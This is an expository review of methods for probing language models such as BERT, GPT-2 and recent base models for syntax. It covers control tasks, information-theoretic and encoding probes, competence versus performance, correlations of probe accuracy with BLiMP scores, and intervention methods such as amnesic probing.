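For the phrase structure [chefs [often [chop onions]]], the axiom predicts that *chop* and *onions* are the closest pair, that *often* is equally close to both, and that *chefs* is equally close to all three other words. If people judge *chefs* to be closer to *chop* than to *often*, either the phrase structure or the axiom is wrong, and the ratings can't show which. A dependency tree would fit that judgment because it links *chefs* directly to *chop*. The psycholinguists who worked out the phrase-based version thought a dependency-based one might be more promising.

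The structural probe's assumption that tree distance equals squared distance after applying $B$ has the same role as the psycholinguists' interpretation axiom. The psycholinguists fixed their axiom before looking at the ratings, which came from people who had not seen the correct trees. The probe's assumption, however, depends on the matrix $B$, which training adjusts to make the assumption fit the linguists' own trees as closely as possible. For BERT-large, $B$ can have over a million weights.

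A good score therefore shows that some way of measuring distance between activations gives the linguist's tree. It doesn't show that the network measures distance in this way, or measures it at all. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the method, says that a probe doesn't show whether a network has learned something, only whether the network encodes it in a form "extractable by my probe".

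The result also depends on what the probe is trained to predict. Researchers later trained a simple parser, with exactly as many weights as the structural probe, to predict the links instead of the distances. It recovered 11.1 percentage points more of the links in English sentences from multilingual BERT than the probe did, but it did much worse at matching the distances. Both used the same network, so neither score measures how much syntax BERT has.

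### Did the probe just learn the task?

Testing a probe on held-out examples doesn't rule out every kind of memorisation, because the same words appear in training and testing. A probe for parts of speech could memorise, word by word, that *chef* is a noun and *the* is an article, and then do well on new sentences. It would need the activations only to identify each word.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how easily a probe can do this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 tags used for English parts of speech. *Chef* might become a preposition, and it would then be a preposition in every sentence. No grammatical property of the word can help with this control task, so the probe has to learn each word's tag separately. They defined a probe's selectivity as

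$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

For the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe predicted 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random tags correctly, a selectivity of 26.0 points (97.2 − 71.2). A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units predicted 97.3% and 92.8% correctly, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The larger probe was 0.1 points more accurate on the real tags and more than 21 points more accurate on the random tags, which only require memorisation.

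Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change their order. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but probes on the second layer were more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's accuracy may be higher because probes can identify individual words more easily there. If so, a researcher who looks only at accuracy could wrongly conclude that grammar is more accessible in the first layer.

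Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised the tags, but not that it memorised the real ones, which followed a pattern that was easier to learn. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer to 10 units, selectivity rose to 16.6 and accuracy on the real task was still 97.2%. The larger probe therefore had more capacity than the task required, and a much smaller one could still recover the information about parts of speech.

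A probe's score on the control task may also depend on the activations, not only on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe built from prompts, which got 74.48% of the random tags right, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test had suggested that it was the most selective. The paper suggests that the activations may carry information that helps with the control task. This is plausible because a probe can use a word's identity to predict its random tag, and a good language model is likely to encode that identity.

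High selectivity also does not show that the activations genuinely encode the property, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, interprets it that way. A control task rules out only the shortcut it reproduces. A probe for subjects that relies on whether a noun names a living thing could do well on real subjects and badly on random labels, and so be highly selective, without detecting subjects as such.

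For this reason, researchers have to design the control around the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether copying a state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to success on a task. Copying earlier states leads to success more often than copying later ones, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position.

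Each probe's score is the probability that it ranks a successful state above an unsuccessful one, where 0.5 is chance. The real probes beat the shuffled ones in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 with Qwen 2.5 7B. Position alone can't explain those differences, though something else that varies among states at the same position could.

### Information and access

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the choice between a probe that learns the task and a probe that finds structure in the activations. They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information, which is how much the activation $R$ reduces uncertainty about the label $T$:

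$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before the activation is known, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterward. A probe's errors can make $H(T \mid R)$ look larger than it is, so on this view the best probe is the most accurate one, however complicated.

This leads to an awkward result. The data-processing inequality states that a calculation can't add information about $T$ to its input. BERT computes its activations from the sentence $S$ and nothing else, so

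$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;\text{BERT}(S)).$$

If no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, it is possible in principle to work backwards from the activations to the sentence. That is a calculation too, which gives

$$I(T;\text{BERT}(S)) \ge I(T;S).$$

Because BERT keeps every sentence distinct, its activations must hold exactly as much information about syntax as the written sentence. So would the activations of a network with random weights that did the same. A perfect probe would therefore measure how much information English sentences carry about their syntax, which tells us nothing about BERT.

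Probing experiments are still informative because real probes are imperfect. Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with fastText, a method that gives each word the same vector in every sentence. BERT's activations reduced the uncertainty about an English word's part of speech from 3.61 bits to 0.23, and fastText's vectors reduced it to 0.39, so most of the information about part of speech came from the word itself. For labels such as "subject" and "object", the uncertainty fell from 4.48 bits to 0.45 with BERT and 1.00 with fastText.

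They summarise the second comparison by saying that BERT offers at most 12% more information than the baseline, which is the difference of 0.55 bits as a share of the original 4.48. BERT also removed more than half of the uncertainty that fastText left, and that figure is more relevant to whether context helps.

In six of the eleven languages, probes identified parts of speech slightly less accurately from BERT than from fastText. If the argument above is right, BERT's activations can't contain less information about parts of speech than fastText's vectors, since one could identify the word from BERT's activation and look up its fastText vector. The information must have been harder for the probes to extract from BERT. Even large probes were therefore measuring how easily information could be extracted as well as how much was there, and Pimentel and colleagues end by calling for a better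 definition of "ease of extraction".

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a measure of how easily a probe can extract labels from a network's activations. It counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A probe that stores a separate answer for each word takes more bits to describe than one that uses a simple pattern. Belinkov notes that this measure revealed differences between real and control tasks without relying on accuracy alone. It makes "easy" more precise, but the result still depends on the kind of probe and the data as well as the network.

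### Syntax or something that goes with it

Even when a probe can easily recover the syntactic links between words, it may be relying on the words' meanings instead of syntax. In "Chefs often chop onions", a probe could link *chop* to *onions* because people chop onions. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this by replacing words with invented ones, as Lewis Carroll did in "Jabberwocky". Our sentence might become "Glorps often plisk drabes". It has the same syntax tree, but the probe can no longer use the meanings of *chop* and *onions* to link them.

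One study trained probes on representations of ordinary sentences from the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT. It then tested the probes on ordinary sentences and on copies containing invented words with the same grammatical endings. A probe that relies only on syntax should score the same on both.

The accuracy of a probe trained to get the links right fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points, but BERT was still 20.4 points ahead of a baseline given only each word's vector and position. The structural probe came closer to failing. It was scored by the correlation between predicted and true tree distances, and its main baseline was a typical tree for a sentence of the same length. BERT's lead over this baseline fell by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 for a tree that joins each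 word to the next.

The probes did worse when the words were replaced with nonsense, but BERT was also at a disadvantage because it had never learned where words like *plisk* tend to occur. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell don't conclude that BERT lacks syntax, and say that a fair test would also train the probe on nonsense. They also point out that even a perfect score would be modest evidence for syntax, because these trees have no labels or directions. A four-word sentence has only 4² = 16 possible trees of this sort, but about three million if each link has a direction and one of 36 labels.

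Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, looked at other shortcuts, using Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. They trained the structural probe and its extension, the polar probe, on 11,827 ordinary English sentences. The polar probe also predicts the direction and type of each link. They generated 80,000 test sentences in which they could vary one thing at a time.

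The probes were less accurate when linked words were further apart in the sentence. Putting three words between the subject and its verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", lowered accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Links deep inside the tree were also harder. At a depth of ten, the probes did no better than distances between the raw activations, which use no trained matrix.

In "The mouse by the cat moves", the polar probe tended to link the verb to both *mouse* and *cat*, which gives the wrong tree. It made more mistakes when the two nouns were both singular or both plural, and when the verb had the wrong ending. People make some similar errors, but they rarely have trouble with a sentence this simple. The blog post on structural probes had shown a few examples in which the subject and verb stayed close in BERT despite several nouns between them. The results on controlled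 sentences suggest that those examples made the probing results look more reliable than they are.

Word predictability made little difference. Diego-Simón and colleagues think this suggests that the probes should work better on nonsense than on long-distance links. The results with invented words are some evidence against that, but the two experiments changed different things. The network has learned meanings for words that are merely unlikely in a sentence, but not for invented words like *plisk*.

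These failures may come from the probes rather than the networks. Diego-Simón and colleagues note that most links in the training sentences join neighbouring words, so the probes may have learned to prefer neighbours. A network might also store long-distance links in a way that no single matrix can reveal. In the same data, the probes recovered links far more accurately than a baseline that used only word order, so a preference for nearby words explains many of their mistakes but not most of their success.

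### Turning the probe around

Swapping nouns or inventing words controls for one correlate at a time. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, try to compare several at once by reversing the direction of prediction. Their encoding probe starts from features that researchers understand and predicts the activations:

$$\text{ordinary probe: } f_l(x) \mapsto z \qquad\quad \text{encoding probe: } (z_1, z_2, \dots, z_k) \mapsto f_l(x)$$

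The probe's score is the share of variation in the activations that it leaves unexplained, so lower is better. The contribution of syntax is measured by how much this share rises when the probe is retrained without the syntactic features. If word identity already accounts for everything that syntax could predict, the share should hardly rise.

They tried the encoding probe on BERT and on versions of wav2vec2, a network that processes speech. In the standard version of wav2vec2, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy but the speech sound with only 70.3%, each at its best layer. The encoding probe gave the opposite ranking. At every layer, removing information about speech sounds raised the unexplained share more than removing the speaker's identity did.

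The contrast was sharper in a version the team had trained further to recognise speakers. In its last layers, an ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds well above the baseline, yet those sounds explained almost none of the variation in the activations. A property can therefore be easy to decode even when it accounts for a tiny part of what the network represents. That part may still matter, since a slight difference in activation could decide the output.

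When Shen and colleagues removed the syntactic features but kept the word vectors, the unexplained share rose in both BERT and the speech networks. They conclude that the networks encode syntactic information beyond what words alone explain. The result is encouraging, but their syntactic features include word position and sentence length as well as parts of speech and tree depth. BERT receives word positions as part of its input, so some of what counts as syntax here may be word order, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

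Removing the word vectors had a larger effect than removing syntax, but this comparison is also uncertain because each word vector has 100 entries, and a set with more entries can explain more. When the team compressed the word vectors to 25 entries for wav2vec2, the vectors kept only about 57% of their contribution, and at 10 entries about 29%. Shen and colleagues therefore put more trust in comparisons of the same feature across networks. They also say that their method, like ordinary probing, is observational and can't establish what the features do in the network's calculation.

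### Why easy access needs explaining

A good probe score still has some value. If activations can't contain more information about syntax than the sentence does, a simple probe's success has to come from how the network arranges that information. This arrangement is a property the network acquired through training.

The comparison between ELMo and the random layer is the best evidence for this. Both start from the same word vectors, combine them with their context, and have activations of the same size. By the argument about information, both should also preserve nearly everything in the sentence. Yet the structural probe recovered 77.0% of the links from the trained layer and 59.8% from the random one. The probe had the same form and training sentences each time, so its own ability to learn can't account for the 17.2-point difference.

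Linear access also matters because the next layer in a network like BERT begins by computing weighted sums of the same activations. That layer could extract in one step anything a linear probe can, whereas the network might need several layers to reproduce what a complicated probe does. Pimentel and colleagues accept that simple probes may be useful for this reason, even though they think large ones give better estimates of information.

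Training may have made trees accessible because they help with prediction, even though nobody gave the network any trees. The blog post on structural probes gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". It contains the words "the store was out of food", but the chef is the one without food, and a network that keeps track of this will make better guesses about the next sentence.

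But accessible information can also be a by-product. Belinkov describes an experiment in which he, Abhilasha Ravichander and Eduard Hovy trained networks on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example. The property could not help the networks with their task, yet probes could still learn to predict it from the activations. Trees may therefore be easy to read from a trained network because it needs them for its task, or because it needs other information that also makes trees easy to read, such as which words tend to occur together.

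## Competence and performance in language models

A claim that a language model knows English grammar can mean several things. To test whether a model distinguishes "Every child has studied" from the ungrammatical "Every child have studied", a researcher can train a probe on the model's activations to tell such sentences apart, check which one the model gives the higher probability, or ask the model which is better. If all these measures reflected a single competence, they should mostly agree, but they often don't.

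Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested models of several sizes in two ways, by measuring the models' probabilities and by asking them direct questions. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) report in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that the two methods gave different results, and that the models often did better on the probability measure. To answer the question, a model has to interpret it, compare two numbered sentences and reply with a 1 or a 2. It could fail at any of these steps without having any trouble with grammatical agreement.

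Probabilities can also mislead about whether a sentence is grammatical. In *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2025) report that GPT-2 assigns a probability of about $2^{-49}$ to "Snails died the old" and about $2^{-55}$ to "The ancient crustaceans expired". The ungrammatical string is about 64 times more probable because its words are more common. Researchers therefore prefer minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ only in the feature they want to test.

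### Can a network fall short of its competence?

Chomsky separated what speakers know from what they do under limits of memory and attention. In *Why large language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition*, Katzir (2023) argues that language models have no such gap between knowledge and performance. His example is "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died". People often misunderstand this sentence at first but understand it when they have more time, so their mistake does not come from their grammar. GPT-3.5 also got such a sentence wrong, but Katzir argues that more time would not help it because its knowledge was flawed.

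It is doubtful that a language model's poor performance always shows a lack of competence. Andrew Lampinen re-examined an earlier study in which people had done better than models on nested sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen.

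An experimental model by Jonas Geiping and colleagues comes closer to Katzir's point about time, because it can repeat part of its calculation as often as the researcher chooses before it answers. Millière and Rathkopf describe how it filled in the blank in a sentence about someone who was putting glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few repetitions it ranked "jars" above "glow sticks", and after more it ranked "glow sticks" higher. The weights did not change, so missing knowledge did not cause the early mistake. This closely parallels Miller and Chomsky's listener, who could handle deeper embedding with more memory and the same grammar.

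Competing mechanisms inside a network can also mask a capacity. Researchers trained small networks on modular addition (clock arithmetic) and found that a network could learn a general method while memorised answers still interfered with its performance on new sums. Its accuracy on those sums improved once further training removed the memorised answers. Millière considers such competition a closer analogue of the distinction between competence and performance in humans than problems with prompts are.

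Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. Performance is how well its behaviour meets that standard in an actual test. Because this definition of competence doesn't mention knowledge, it avoids a dispute about whether networks know anything, but it doesn't specify which conditions are ideal or how much help they may include.

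### Probe accuracy against grammar tests

The derivational theory of complexity predicted how hard a sentence is from the number of rules in its derivation. Its nearest modern counterpart tries to predict a model's scores on grammar tests from how well a probe recovers syntax trees from the model's activations. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* on 32 open models with 14 million to 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

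Agarwal and colleagues trained three kinds of probe on newspaper sentences. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe turns distances between activations into a tree. The orthogonal probe is a variant that can only rotate and rescale the activations. The head-word probe predicts which word each word depends on. To make the probes rely less on word meaning, the researchers subtracted each word's initial, context-free vector from its activations.

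For behaviour they used BLiMP, a collection of 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs, such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. They then fitted a line through the 32 models:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \epsilon$$

Here $y$ is a model's accuracy on BLiMP, $x$ is the share of links that the probe recovered in BLiMP's grammatical sentences, and $\epsilon$ is the error. If models with more readable trees are better at grammar, the slope $\beta_1$ should be clearly positive.

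A positive slope could also arise because some models have better activations in general, and these help with every task. So Agarwal and colleagues added a control probe for a task that needs no syntax. The probe predicts how far apart two words of the same part of speech are in GloVe, a set of word vectors that ignore context. They trained it on the layers that had worked best for the structural and head-word probes.

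| Probe | Slope | *p* | Adjusted $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control, structural probe's layers | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
| Control, head-word probe's layers | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 |

The adjusted $R^2$ is roughly the share of the variation in BLiMP scores that the fitted line explains, and it can fall slightly below zero when the line explains nothing. For the structural probe, it was about 5%. The only significant slope was for a control probe, and it was tiny.

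The team also looked at 13 grammatical phenomena separately. For subject-verb agreement, where one would most expect a tree to help, the structural probe's slope was slightly negative and not significant. The exception was agreement between a reflexive pronoun and its noun, as in the sentences about the cats, where both the structural probe (slope 0.165, *p* = 0.019) and the orthogonal probe (0.173, *p* = 0.002) predicted the scores.

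Agarwal and colleagues distrust this result because the control probe also predicted scores on one phenomenon, irregular word forms (*p* = 0.009), although it was not trained on anything related. With so many combinations of probe and phenomenon, a few will correlate by chance. But the control did not predict scores on reflexives, and adding it to the regression left the structural probe's slope almost unchanged, at 0.168, so the correlation for reflexives may be real.

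A score for whole trees might hide a relation between the probe's success and the model's that holds for the one link that matters. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", that link joins *prints* and *aggravate*, since a model that took *vase* for the subject would prefer *aggravates*. For four difficult sets of pairs, the team checked whether the model got a pair right when the structural probe had found this link, and wrong when it had not. In three of the sets, the two outcomes matched only 40–60% of the time for most models. If the outcomes were unrelated and the probe and the model each succeeded half the time, they would match 50% of the time, but the right baseline depends on how often each actually succeeds.

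### What a defender of probing can answer

Thirty-two models is a small sample, and many come from the same families, so they are not independent. The reported figures imply that the 95% interval for the structural probe's slope is roughly −0.04 to 0.30. A model that scores ten points higher on the probe could therefore do slightly worse on BLiMP or up to three points better. The data rule out a strong relation but not a modest one. Most of the models also scored high on BLiMP, which left little variation to predict.

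A network could also use its trees on every sentence without producing the predicted correlation. To choose *aggravate*, it needs the link to *prints*, but it also needs the information that *prints* is plural and that the verb must match. The probe also misses some links that the network may have. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that probes do badly on links between distant words, and Agarwal and colleagues chose difficult sets in which other words separate the linked pair.

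These are fair replies, and they resemble the ones that defenders of transformational grammar gave. The failed prediction assumed that the network uses the tree, that the probe measures the tree well, and that the tree largely determines the score. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so their results don't show that the models ignore syntax trees. But the results do undermine treating a higher probe score as a sign of better grammar. A defender who accepts that the probe score needn't track behaviour has to say what else it predicts.

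### Grammar that probabilities don't show

That experiment used the probabilities as the standard for testing the probes. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested both the probes and the probabilities against judgments about which sentences are grammatical.

The researchers took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each. They added one to five random words to some copies, removed one to five words from others, and shuffled five neighbouring words in the rest. They then trained a linear probe to tell originals from damaged copies, using the activation at the last token. The six models, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, were all base models, which are trained to predict text but not trained further as assistants.

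The probe never saw the test sentences during training. Its rival was the model's average log probability per token,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}),$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. For BLiMP, Wang and colleagues counted how often each method scored the grammatical member of a pair higher. They also mixed all the sentences together and computed the AUC, the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. CoLA and SyntaxGym are two further collections of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The 95% intervals for two of the models, one with a large advantage for the probe and one with a small one, were:

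| Test | Gemma-2-9B, probability | Gemma-2-9B, probe | OLMo-3-7B, probability | OLMo-3-7B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, pairs correct | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.79–0.80 | 0.80–0.81 |
| BLiMP, AUC | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.71–0.72 |
| CoLA, AUC | 0.62–0.65 | 0.79–0.81 | 0.68–0.70 | 0.74–0.76 |
| SyntaxGym, AUC | 0.49–0.54 | 0.67–0.71 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.55–0.60 |

Gemma assigns the higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair three times in four. When sentences are unrelated, its probabilities hardly separate the grammatical ones from the ungrammatical ones, and the probe does this much better.

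On pairs that test reflexives or ellipsis (the omission of words that the listener can fill in), however, probability beat the probe in all six models. So each measure picked up some distinctions that the other blurred or missed.

The probe might detect implausible sentences rather than ungrammatical ones. To check this, Wang and colleagues used pairs like "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", which are both grammatical but not equally plausible. The probe did worse than probability on these pairs, as expected if it detects grammar. The probe also worked in other languages, although it was trained on English. With Gemma-2-9B, it raised the AUC for Russian from 0.47 to 0.65, and the share of correct Chinese pairs from 0.62 to 0.75. The gains were smaller with the smallest Llama model, and on Dutch pairs probability did better than the probe in all four models tested.

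They also asked the models directly, with a few examples in the prompt. The probe did better than these answers for every model on every English collection, and the smallest models were close to guessing on BLiMP. Someone who relied only on the answers would conclude that these models know almost no grammar, even though the probe suggests they know a good deal.

Katzir wrote that the distinction between likely and grammatical is "entirely foreign" to language models. Wang and colleagues take their results as evidence against this. The results are some evidence, because the probe's scores correlated only weakly or moderately with the probabilities (between 0.09 and 0.47). But Katzir can reply that the boundary came from the experimenters' labels and the probe rather than from the model. The study doesn't show that a model uses this boundary when it chooses a word. The probe was also trained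 using crudely damaged sentences, so it may partly track how disrupted a sentence is. But "The cats licked itself" has no missing or shuffled words, so that kind of disruption can't explain all of the probe's success.

### Which models, and which grammar?

Such results may not extend beyond the languages and models that researchers have studied. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in language models, with 1,015 results, published up to July 2025. English was the only language in 69% of the articles, and 91% included it. BERT alone accounted for 30% of the results, and BERT and its variants together for 58%.

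The studies also concentrated on parts of speech, agreement and tree structure, because English has annotated data and tools for them. Far fewer examined phenomena where syntax interacts with meaning, such as which noun a pronoun can refer to. Models seem to do better on the phenomena that were studied more. In the studies that reported separate BLiMP scores, the median was above 85% for each kind of agreement, but below 75% for quantifiers such as *every* and for restrictions on forming questions.

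Some of the apparent weakness may come from the measure, because BLiMP scores are based on the probabilities a model assigns to sentences. For Gemma-2-9B, Wang and colleagues' probe raised accuracy on quantifiers from 0.62 to 0.84 and on restrictions on questions from 0.65 to 0.78. But for OLMo-2-7B, the probe slightly lowered accuracy on quantifiers, so the measure can't be the whole explanation.

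Graichen and colleagues found hardly any pure probing studies of models that predict the next word, the kind behind today's chatbots. Much of what researchers know about decodable syntax therefore concerns BERT and its relatives. The two recent studies add evidence on next-word models, which include 21 of Agarwal and colleagues' models and all six of Wang and colleagues'. None of these has more than about nine billion parameters, so much larger models may not show the same gaps.

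### Denying too much and crediting too much

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, asked when a machine's odd failures reveal a real difference in capacity from humans and when they are superficial. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, give the example of a child who may fail a test of whether she understands that other people can have false beliefs because she misunderstood the question. Similarly, a base model that can't reply in the required format may still assign a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one.

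Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that every failure on a test shows a lack of the competence being tested. They regard this as one form of anthropocentric bias, the unjustified use of human standards. Another form is dismissing a model's success because the model reached it differently from how a human would. A network with a general method for addition is competent at it even if no person adds that way, though a network that has only memorised a table of sums is not.

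The human standard may also be too high. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Futrell and Mahowald report that GPT-2 preferred the right verb in 79% of sentences with a singular subject, such as "The key to the cabinets is", and in all of those with a plural subject. People get about 85% right on this kind of task. A critic who takes GPT-2's mistakes as proof that it lacks the rule should explain why people's mistakes don't prove the same about them.

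The opposite mistake is to explain away every failure that counts against a competence. A dispute about analogies shows how easily this can happen. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models match or beat the average person on puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then rearranged the alphabet, and the models did worse. Webb's team replied that the new version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly, so the failure is weak evidence about their ability to draw analogies.

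Millière and Rathkopf find Webb's explanation plausible, and it may be right. But if a defender can blame each new failure on some other weakness, the claim that models can reason by analogy no longer predicts anything. Psychologists made the same complaint about linguists who blamed awkward results on performance. Researchers can test Webb's explanation, though, by letting the models use a tool to count. The models should then recover on the rearranged alphabet, and if they don't, counting was not the main problem.

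This mistake is easy to make under two of the candidate definitions of competence. If competence means that *some* probe can decode a property, the claim that a model has it is nearly impossible to refute. Pimentel and colleagues' argument implies that a sufficiently powerful probe can decode the property from any activations that keep every sentence distinct. If competence means that the model succeeds with *some* prompt, the prompt itself may supply the ability. The examples in Lampinen's prompts could have shown the models what the task was, or taught them something about nested sentences that they lacked.

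### Making a competence claim testable

A researcher could separate these possibilities by borrowing the logic of Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. The researcher would invent an agreement rule that no language has and give the model as many examples of it as of the English rule. If the model follows both rules equally well, its success shows that it learns quickly from examples. If it follows only the English rule, the examples probably drew on something it had already learned.

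Researchers also have to choose the measure in advance. Gemma-2-9B gets 83% of BLiMP's subject–verb agreement pairs right when scored by the probabilities it assigns, and the probe gets 95% right from the same model's activations. Someone who sees both numbers and then calls 95% the model's true competence is doing what the psychologists did when they recounted transformations until the counts fitted the times. She should instead say beforehand what the 95% predicts about the model's behaviour.

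Suppose a researcher thinks that a model has the rule for subject-verb agreement, but that plural nouns between the subject and verb interfere with it, as in "The key to the cabinets". Then the model's errors should be concentrated in sentences with such nouns, and should largely disappear when she replaces *cabinets* with *cabinet*. The rule should also carry over to nouns and verbs that the model has rarely seen together. If the errors are just as common without the interfering noun, or if the model succeeds only with familiar combinations, she should give up the claim. Geiping's model allows an even cleaner test, because a researcher can change the amount of computation without changing the sentence, the prompt or the weights.

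## Testing use by intervening on the network

Probes and grammar tests leave a network unchanged. To find out whether the network uses a property, researchers have to change the state that carries the property and check whether the output changes. A high probe score doesn't show use, because networks often encode information they don't use.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), using networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained networks on the 69,652 sentence pairs, from a collection of 392,702, in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help a network find the answer. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on equally many pairs with mixed tenses.

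They then trained probes to distinguish past from present. In one of the networks, the probe was right 82.8% of the time when the network had been trained only on the past tense and 82.9% when it had been trained on mixed tenses. Guessing gives 50%. The same comparison gave 78.8% and 79.5% for the number of the subject (singular or plural), and 75.5% and 76.1% for the number of the object.

Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors that the networks started with. When the networks started with random vectors, the probes' accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, but it was still no lower for networks whose task didn't require tense than for those whose task did. In an artificial version of the task, a network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and half the strings contained a *c* in a random place. Probes detected the *c* well above chance, though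 less well in smaller networks. Training rewards right answers and doesn't penalise a network for carrying information it never uses.

### Three ways to change an activation

Suppose a probe can predict from GPT-2's activations whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and a researcher wants to know whether GPT-2 uses this information to choose between *is* and *are*. Let $h$ be the activation vector and $w$ the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1. If we ignore the bias, the probe predicts plural when $w \cdot h$ is positive and singular when it is negative.

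She can remove the property by projection, which means subtracting the part of the activation that lies along $w$:

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

If $w$ = (0.6, 0.8) and $h$ = (2, 1), then $w \cdot h$ = 2 and $h'$ = (0.8, −0.6). The probe's total for $h'$ is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so it can no longer distinguish singular from plural. The researcher then runs the rest of GPT-2 on $h'$. If GPT-2 starts to confuse *is* and *are*, its choice between them depended on something that lay along $w$. Removal therefore tests necessity, like the damage to the hundred-sentence network that Evans's proposal suggests.

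Patching means copying an activation from one run of the network into another. "The sheep near the gate" can be singular or plural, while "The dogs near the gate" is plural. The researcher saves the activation at *dogs*, replaces the activation at *sheep* with it, and lets the sheep run continue. If GPT-2 now gives *are* a higher probability than *is*, the copied activation was sufficient for that answer, given the rest of the run. Copying from *sheep* to *dogs* tests necessity instead, because it removes the plural noun's activation and leaves everything else in place.

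Steering means pushing an activation along a direction. A common choice is the difference between the average activation for plural subjects and the average for singular ones:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(\mu_{\text{plural}} - \mu_{\text{singular}})$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. If GPT-2 prefers *are* after the push, the push was sufficient to produce that preference. This doesn't establish necessity, since GPT-2 may normally get grammatical number from somewhere else.

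A network can use a state that isn't necessary for its output, because a second copy would take over if the first were missing. A state can also be sufficient to produce an output without normally being used, because editing the state may start a calculation that never happens otherwise. Most of the work in these experiments therefore goes into the controls.

### Removing grammar from BERT

Removing one direction is rarely enough, because a new probe can often find the same property along another. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore trained a linear probe, removed its directions from BERT's activations, and repeated the process with new probes until a probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the resulting activations.

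They did this for six properties at BERT's last layer. The input included the word BERT had to predict, so accuracy was 94% before the removal. As a control, they also removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels (such as "subject") | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
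| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Starts of phrases | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Ends of phrases | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes found the starts and ends of phrases far more accurately than guessing, which would be right about 59% of the time, yet BERT predicted words slightly better without this information. Dependency labels were the hardest property to decode, and removing them harmed word prediction the most. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the harm caused by removal (*p* = 0.87).

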